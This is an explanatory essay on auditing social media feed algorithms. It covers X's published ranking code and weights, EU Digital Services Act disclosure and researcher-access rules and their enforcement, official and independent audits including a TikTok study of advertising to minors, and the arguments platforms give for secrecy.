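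The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. It also exempted their posts from the rule that a post could reach strangers only if someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author. The July 2023 code boosted creators eligible to sell subscriptions by a factor of 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for others. By 2025, these boosts had either been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran.

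Payment may still buy reach in less obvious ways. The author's paid status is one of Navi's inputs, so the model could have learned to raise or lower subscribers' scores by any amount. The repository also still contains an older service that puts subscribers' posts first by default, and the code for push notifications still calls it. Outsiders could read the size of the advantage from the code in 2023, but measuring it in 2025 would have required access to the model to score the same post with and without the check mark.

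### What code adds to tests of outputs

Several studies found that X's feeds tilt to the right but couldn't identify the cause, which code can help narrow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of conservative posts and 10 per cent of liberal posts come from subscribers, and that the posts are otherwise equally engaging. The 2023 code doubled the scores of subscribers' posts when ranking them for people who didn't follow the author. For those readers, the average conservative post gets a factor of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, and the average liberal post gets 1.1. Conservative posts then score 18 per cent higher on average, although the formula contains nothing about politics.

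A comparison of feeds would detect this tilt and might lead researchers to suspect a political preference. Someone who had read the code would know to compare subscribers with non-subscribers of the same political leaning. If the tilt disappeared, the norm would be a preference for paying customers. This also affects who is responsible. Bekavac and Mayer point out that American and European law protect platforms from liability for what users post, but not in the same way for their own design decisions. (In 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether the American protection covers recommendations.)

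But the code alone couldn't show that subscribers caused the tilt, because it doesn't record how often a multiplier was applied, to whose posts, or with what value. Bekavac and Mayer say that their findings concern the released code, not what X's users see. They recommend combining code audits with tests of outputs, such as tests using sock puppet accounts.

### The second repository

The repository X published in January 2026 replaced most of the older system with a ranking model adapted from Grok. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers didn't consider the release useful for understanding how X works. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that the final Grok model and information about its training data were missing. An update in May still left out the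 ranking weights, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*.

X published the weights on 13 August. It also added filters, model settings and code for training the ranking model, which made the repository 10 to 15 times larger, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists the main values. Four of them have a counterpart in the figures from 2023:

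| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures come from documentation in a companion repository, where a reply had a weight of 75, equal to 150 likes, if the post's author responded to it. Published values for a plain reply differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), puts it at 27 reposts, which would be 54 likes, while the listing in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, puts it at 27 likes. Narayanan noticed in 2023 that the file had already changed once since its release, which may explain the difference.

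By August 2026, a reply counted 10 times as much as a like. Copying a link to the post had the largest positive weight among the usual actions, at 20. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, clicking "Not interested" −43.2 and blocking the author −31.2.

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. People quickly misread the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X's engineers added a comment the next day to correct this.

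In the invented example from the start of this reference, post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and post B has 0.04 and 0.05. With the published weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, so B ranks first. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report B, that lowers B's score by 0.234 to 0.036, which puts it below A.

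Because the weights allow for how common each action is, they are a poor guide to what X values most. Muting has a larger penalty than blocking, but that doesn't show that X considers muting worse. If the average predicted chance is 0.05 for a like and 0.0005 for a copied link (also invented figures), likes add 0.025 to the average score and copied links add only 0.01, even though a copied link has forty times the weight. To find out which actions affect the ranking most, researchers would need to know how the predictions vary between posts, and X hasn't published its predictions for real users.

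The new code also shows who counts as a friend in the reply boost that Nikita Bier described. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who read the repository with the help of AI, the boost applies to original posts by people who follow the viewer and are followed back. X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, rather than multiplying it by 15, so the reply prediction counts four times as much as it does for other posts. Because the boost is limited to mutual follows, it is more likely to have reduced the mismatch of values that Epstein and colleagues had found.

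*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes what happens after the sum. To keep one author from filling the feed, the system multiplies each further post by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked above it. The second post keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent. A factor of 0.75 still applies to posts from strangers, and to replies and reposts from followed accounts. In this description it seems to apply only once, so the sample reply would now keep 75 per cent of its score instead of 56. One eligible post by a little-known author can also move up to around the fifteenth place.

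Advertising can change the order again. By default, the system separates posts that are safe for brands from those that aren't, and may rearrange them so that ads appear beside suitable posts. Someone comparing feeds could easily mistake this commercial norm for part of the ranking. The system can also reuse a set of scored posts for three minutes, so an auditor who refreshes twice within that time may not get independent samples.

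Part of Bekavac and Mayer's audit was therefore already out of date when it appeared, three months after the August release. They were right that the first repository lacks the ranking weights, but X has since published weights for its newer system, which has probably replaced the one they studied. They explain that X's help pages still refer to the first repository and that they began their work before the second appeared.

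Their point about the models holds up better. Phoenix, a switched-off alternative in the 2025 code, is now the main ranking model, and outsiders can inspect its design and run versions of it on synthetic data that X supplies. Such tests could show whether the design allows a check mark to raise a post's score, but not what the live model has learned from X's users. The situation is less clear for the definitions of the safety labels. Antipov reports that the release includes code for assessing spam and abuse, so some of the criteria may now be open to inspection, and tracing the code backwards through the new repository would show which.

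Readers of the new code already disagree about one of its simpler rules, the age limit on posts. Antipov writes that the system removes posts older than 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that the limit varies by source and calls a universal cutoff too broad a description.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository received only two substantial updates in the following two and a half years. In January 2026 he promised to repeat the new release every four weeks (PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes the post). Frequent releases would help auditors match the code to the feeds they record, but wouldn't prove that X's servers run the same code with the same settings.

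X's "Under the Hood" tool now lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels on their account and posts, including labels that could have limited who saw them. If enough people shared these files, researchers could estimate how often X applies each label, which they can't learn from the code. The files give totals and don't cover individual posts, so researchers couldn't tell from them whether a given label was deserved.

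In July 2026 Musk went further and promised to publish all of X's code after a security review, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source"). He also said that X would invite third parties to verify that the running system matches the public code. This would address the most basic doubt about these releases, but the reviewers would need to see the live settings as well as the software. Antipov notes that some parameters depend on a user's experimental group, so the same code can produce two people's feeds using different parameter values.

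## European disclosure rules and the barriers that remain

X chose to publish its code and could stop at any time. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some disclosure about recommenders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, YouTube and Amazon, though Amazon is challenging its inclusion in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

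The law's definition of a recommender system, which Meßmer and Degeling (2023) quote in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, includes systems that order a user's search results, so it covers Amazon's product ranking as well as social media feeds.

### What companies must disclose

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why, but it doesn't require numbers. In the example at the start of this reference, post A was likelier to get a like and post B a reply. A would come first if a reply counted as much as a like, but B would if it counted ten times as much. A platform could truthfully name likes and replies as its main criteria in either case. The 1984 American rule for flight reservation systems went further by making operators disclose how they weighted each criterion.

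Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out its expectations for this option in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It said platforms should present the choices equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled feed, and stop collecting data to profile them while the other feed is on. Auditors can use the non-profiled feed as a baseline, but it also reflects norms, since a platform could fill it with the newest posts or the most popular ones.

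Articles 34 and 35 require the companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children's health. The law lists recommender design as a factor in these risks but doesn't specify what a feed should promote. Each company decides for itself which harms its ranking might cause and what to do about them, and an outside auditor reviews its work every year.

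Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators make a company explain the design and logic of its recommender, and lets researchers apply for data. Bekavac and Mayer note that the provision on researchers' access does not exclude source code, although it doesn't mention it either. A company that breaks the DSA risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, unless it settles beforehand by making binding commitments.

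### Researchers' requests in 2026

Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU.

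The European Commission published detailed rules for researchers' access to platforms' internal data in July 2025 and promised "unprecedented access" (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). In May 2026, officials were still meeting with the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

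By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications for internal data. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported this in a lecture that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants must apply separately for each platform and answer several rounds of questions from regulators. They also have to guess what to ask for, because companies' data catalogues are still superficial. Requests for public data have also often failed or stalled.

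The companies told the Commission that their data were too sensitive to entrust to researchers, but Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data. The companies and researchers also disagree about what the law covers. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the DSA never defines "data" and that companies take advantage of this by offering predefined sets of anonymous totals. A study of ranking needs to know the order of items in one person's feed, which totals can't show.

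Platforms can also object on grounds of trade secrecy. Under Article 40, a platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose confidential information or create a serious security weakness, but it must then suggest another way to meet the request. In September it was unclear how broadly this objection would apply, because regulators had not yet approved any request. Researchers who are turned away can't rely on the courts either, since Peers says it remains unclear whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

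### Enforcement, from data access to ranking

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in what EU Reporter describes as the first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The decision covered misleading blue check marks, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers who wanted public data. According to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026), the barriers to researchers accounted for €40 million of the fine. X had taken too narrow a view of who counted as a researcher, handled applications badly, and limited how much data people could collect. Its terms of service also banned scraping, even by researchers with a right to the data.

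In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy its breaches of the Digital Services Act. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that it did so although the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall. X got six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan under closer supervision.

The X fine did not concern how the company ranks posts. The Commission first directly challenged a platform's ranking choices on 6 November 2026, when it issued preliminary findings against TikTok. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The Commission objects that the For You feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject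 is sadness, isolation or body image. The Wall Street Journal had found much the same in 2021 using bots.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)) and can still contest them. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, and the Commission faulted it for not analysing them properly or acting on them. The law is supposed to work this way, but a company's lawyers might conclude that the company should disclose less in its next assessment.

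Other cases concern ranking only in part. In July 2026, the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design, citing personalised recommendations alongside infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's commitments in December cover reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions (Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026)). A €550 million fine on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress concerned illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

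### What the official auditors tested

In the yearly audits under the DSA, unlike most audits in this field, the company chooses, pays and cooperates with the auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

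The auditors followed a general standard for checking company statements. They read documents, watched procedures, interviewed staff, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. These methods suit a recommender less well than a payroll system, because a payroll system will probably work tomorrow as it did today, while a recommender keeps learning and engineers constantly test new versions of it.

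| Platform | How auditors checked that feed options work | How auditors checked that the platform knows who is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Said they had validated the sorting of adults and minors, but gave no method or accuracy figure |
| Facebook and Instagram | Confirmed that the options were available and easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated |
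| TikTok | Said they lacked the evidence to judge the options over the whole period | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of a Commission investigation |

The check on Facebook and Instagram shows that a switch exists but not what it does. The YouTube check is better, but the report doesn't give the size of the change in recommendations. If turning off profiling changed only one video in 50, the user would still have "influenced" the feed.

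Solarova and colleagues noticed that when auditors admitted the limits of their tests, they reached negative conclusions, while unsupported claims passed. If this pattern is general, it rewards auditors for being less candid. But only KPMG admitted such limits, and it audited only TikTok, so the pattern could come from one firm's caution or one platform's problems. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the technical details may be in confidential annexes.

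Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that vague rules could lead to "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to make their practices look legitimate. In 2026, however, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site and rated its protection of minors as non-compliant for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

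Meßmer and Degeling wanted auditors to turn each broad risk into a specific scenario, such as a young adult in a personal crisis whose feed fills with videos about self-harm, and then measure how often it happens. Solarova and colleagues proposed doing this with simulated users, and much the same team has since tried it on TikTok.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

Outside auditors usually have to choose the norm they test, as the researchers in Kyrgyzstan did with local parents. Here, the norm comes from Article 28(2), which bans advertising based on profiling to anyone a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18.

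Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested this in Germany in December 2025. They ran pairs of sock puppet accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. After a day of training, each account used TikTok for an hour a day for ten days. It watched, liked and bookmarked videos on its subject and skipped the rest.

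The six accounts received 7,095 videos. A vision-language model labelled 1,346 of them as advertising and sorted these into formal advertisements, which someone pays TikTok to show, and promotions that creators or brands post without paying TikTok. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's labels about 90 per cent of the time.

For each account, the researchers calculated

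profiling effect = share of its ads that match its interest − share of ads on that subject shown to the other accounts in its age group

The minor interested in beauty received 148 promotions from creators and brands, of which 136 (91.9 per cent) were about beauty. For the other two minors, 5.6 per cent were about beauty, so the effect is 86.3 percentage points.

| Account | Formal ads matching its interest | Profiling effect | Other promotions matching its interest | Profiling effect |
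|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | −23.8 | 136 of 148 | 86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 16.4 | 154 of 240 | 60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | n/a | 40 of 45 | 83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 10.4 | 214 of 233 | 67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 33.3 | 41 of 44 | 93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 14.4 | 82 of 93 | 87.3 |

The researchers conclude that TikTok obeys the letter of the law because it doesn't profile minors for formal advertisements. The evidence that it doesn't profile them is thin, since the three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them and the one statistically significant result, for gaming, suggests profiling. The study does clearly show that TikTok gave two of the three minors far fewer formal advertisements than their adult partners.

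The large effects for other promotions are much more reliable, but they don't show that TikTok targets advertising. These promotions are ordinary videos in the feed. An account that likes every beauty video will get more beauty videos, and some of those will be selling something. The researchers could have checked this by calculating the same effect for videos that weren't selling anything. If it were just as large, that would mean the recommender doesn't take into account whether a video is commercial.

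The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but it counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. The ban therefore doesn't cover a creator's paid praise for a face cream, and an auditor can find a teenager's feed full of such tailored promotions without finding a breach. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 promotions of this kind that minors saw in the study. The researchers want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose instead, and to make platforms responsible for missing labels.

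### A false reason that fits the facts

Article 27 relies on companies to describe their systems truthfully. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), the French computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan examined whether a user could detect an untruthful description. They compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but blames his shoes. If the man is wearing trainers, he can't prove that they weren't the reason.

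In their model, the service bases its decisions on some features it can admit to using (l) and some it wants to hide (d). For any single decision, the service can invent a rule that uses only l and gives the same result, then explain that rule instead of the real one. Suppose a video platform secretly holds back videos from one region. When a creator there asks why nobody saw her eight-second clip, the platform replies that it doesn't recommend clips under ten seconds, which fits everything she can observe.

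To expose the lie, she needs what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two cases that match on every admitted feature but get different decisions:

l₁ = l₂, but decision(l₁, d₁) ≠ decision(l₂, d₂)

If a friend in another region posts the same clip and the platform recommends it, length can't be the real reason the first post wasn't recommended. Such a pair is hard to find without knowing which feature is hidden. If one pair in 1,000 exposed a false explanation (an invented figure), testing 1,000 random pairs would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one such pair, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 3,000 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan concluded that an observer's chance of catching a false explanation is low in practice.

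The problem is worse for recommenders than in their model, because the admitted features include predictions about each viewer, which outsiders can't see, let alone hold constant. Experiments and chance also make feeds differ. If a creator showed that two identical clips had fared differently, the platform could reply that the two audiences had different tastes, and she couldn't tell whether that was the reason. Somebody inside the company could find out by running the model twice and changing only the region. A reliable check therefore needs access to the running system. Regulators can demand that access, but X's published code doesn't provide it because the trained models are missing.

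Some false explanations are easier to catch. TikTok used to let people see why it had recommended a video, and Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues tested these reasons in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), partly with accounts whose behaviour they controlled. Solarova and colleagues recount that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers didn't need to find an incoherent pair to show that this was false, because they knew what the accounts had done.

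A careless template would produce the same error, so this doesn't prove that TikTok was hiding something or show why it chose the videos. An explanation that passes the test could still be wrong about the cause. "You watched similar videos" may be true of an account but have had nothing to do with the recommendation. Solarova and colleagues found that explanatory features from the original study had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit. They also worry that official auditors may treat such explanations as evidence of compliance.

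### Projects that companies stopped

Companies have also used their terms of service against researchers. A Swedish team studying the music streaming service Spotify used bots as listeners and set up a small record label to see how the company handled music. In 2017 the company's lawyers told the researchers that their methods broke Spotify's terms, and the company complained to the Swedish Research Council, which was funding the project. The researchers finished anyway and described the dispute in their book *Spotify Teardown* (2019).

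AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, shut down its study of Instagram in July 2021 after Facebook, which owns Instagram, objected. From 2020 about 1,500 volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. An early analysis suggested that Instagram was more likely to show photographs with bare skin than other pictures by the same people. Facebook called the method flawed. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the extension broke its ban on automated data collection. It also cited European privacy law, because the feeds contained posts by people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch understood this as a threat to sue, which Facebook denied.

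A few weeks later, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory. Their volunteers used a browser extension to copy the political advertisements they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. Facebook said an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users' privacy. An FTC official replied publicly that the order allowed Facebook to make an exception for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook should have consulted the agency before invoking the order.

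All three projects needed only what an ordinary user could see, not code or internal data. Platforms were also restricting official access to public data. Twitter withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading (Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

European rules have become somewhat more favourable to researchers. Solarova and colleagues admit that their TikTok bots may have broken the company's terms, but argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks. The Commission's objection to X's scraping ban partly supports their argument. But copying public posts is a milder breach than running false accounts, and neither Article 40(12) nor the X decision clearly settles whether researchers may run such accounts.

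### The law in the United States

American researchers have no general right to platform data comparable to Article 40, but they face less risk of prosecution than they once did. Sandvig and other researchers went to court because they feared that breaking a website's terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that it wasn't a crime. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that scraping public web pages probably doesn't violate the act.

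Companies can still sue for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, the scraper in that 2022 case, later lost to LinkedIn on this ground. Judges have set some limits. In January 2024 one ruled that Meta's terms didn't stop a company from scraping public pages while logged out. In March another dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research using scraped posts, and wrote that the case was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. These rulings are little help to researchers studying personalised feeds, which usually require an account and therefore acceptance of the terms.

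The First Amendment complicates any American version of Article 27. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". A company that wants this protection therefore has a reason to say that its feed expresses a view about what deserves to be seen, although many companies have denied this for years.

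Politics has added to the uncertainty. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pushing American platforms towards censorship. They included the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

Lawsuits over harm to children have achieved some of what disclosure laws haven't. In August 2026 Meta agreed to default time limits and fewer late-night hours for American teenagers as part of a multibillion-dollar settlement, which still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to establish independently whether such measures work. Evaluating changes to a feed would require data that Meta holds.

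### The case for secrecy

Companies say that spammers would exploit a published ranking formula. Sometimes they would, but secrecy only partly prevents manipulation. YouTube's "reply girls" exploited its recommendations without a published formula, and professional manipulators can run far more tests than most academics. X's release of its weights in August 2026 will test the companies' argument, which will be stronger if spam grows noticeably worse on X than elsewhere.

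The strength of the privacy argument depends on what researchers request. A weight such as "reply = 5" contains no personal data, but training data and individual feeds do. Sharing personal data with researchers carries a real risk. In the 2010s, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook data collected through an academic's personality quiz. This risk justifies secure storage and checks on applicants, which Article 40 already requires, more than a general refusal to share data. Companies also apply the privacy argument inconsistently if, as Weller says, they sell the same kind of data.

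Of the reasons companies give for secrecy, competition is the hardest for outsiders to assess. Narayanan doubts that it justifies withholding descriptions of the ranking. The argument is stronger for trained models, because they cost a great deal to build and a competitor could use them immediately.

All three arguments are much stronger against publication than against confidential access. A vetted researcher who examines a model on the company's own machines doesn't tip off spammers, expose users or supply a competitor. But other people can't check the work. Readers of the first DSA audits, for example, can't see the confidential annexes. The academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020 faced another limit, because they could ask only about parts of the system they knew existed. Confidential access works better when the researchers choose the questions and may publish the answers, whatever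 they are.

The results of companies' internal tests, in which engineers try out changes to a platform, may be the most useful records for studying norms, and researchers have already requested them. A list of weights shows what a company settled on, while test results would also show which alternatives it tried, what each did to users, and which result it preferred. They contain few secrets that a spammer could use, and a regulator could remove the personal data without losing much. But they would also reveal the most about a company's priorities, as the TikTok document on the withheld safeguard did, so companies have a reason to resist disclosure that is unrelated to spam, privacy or competition.
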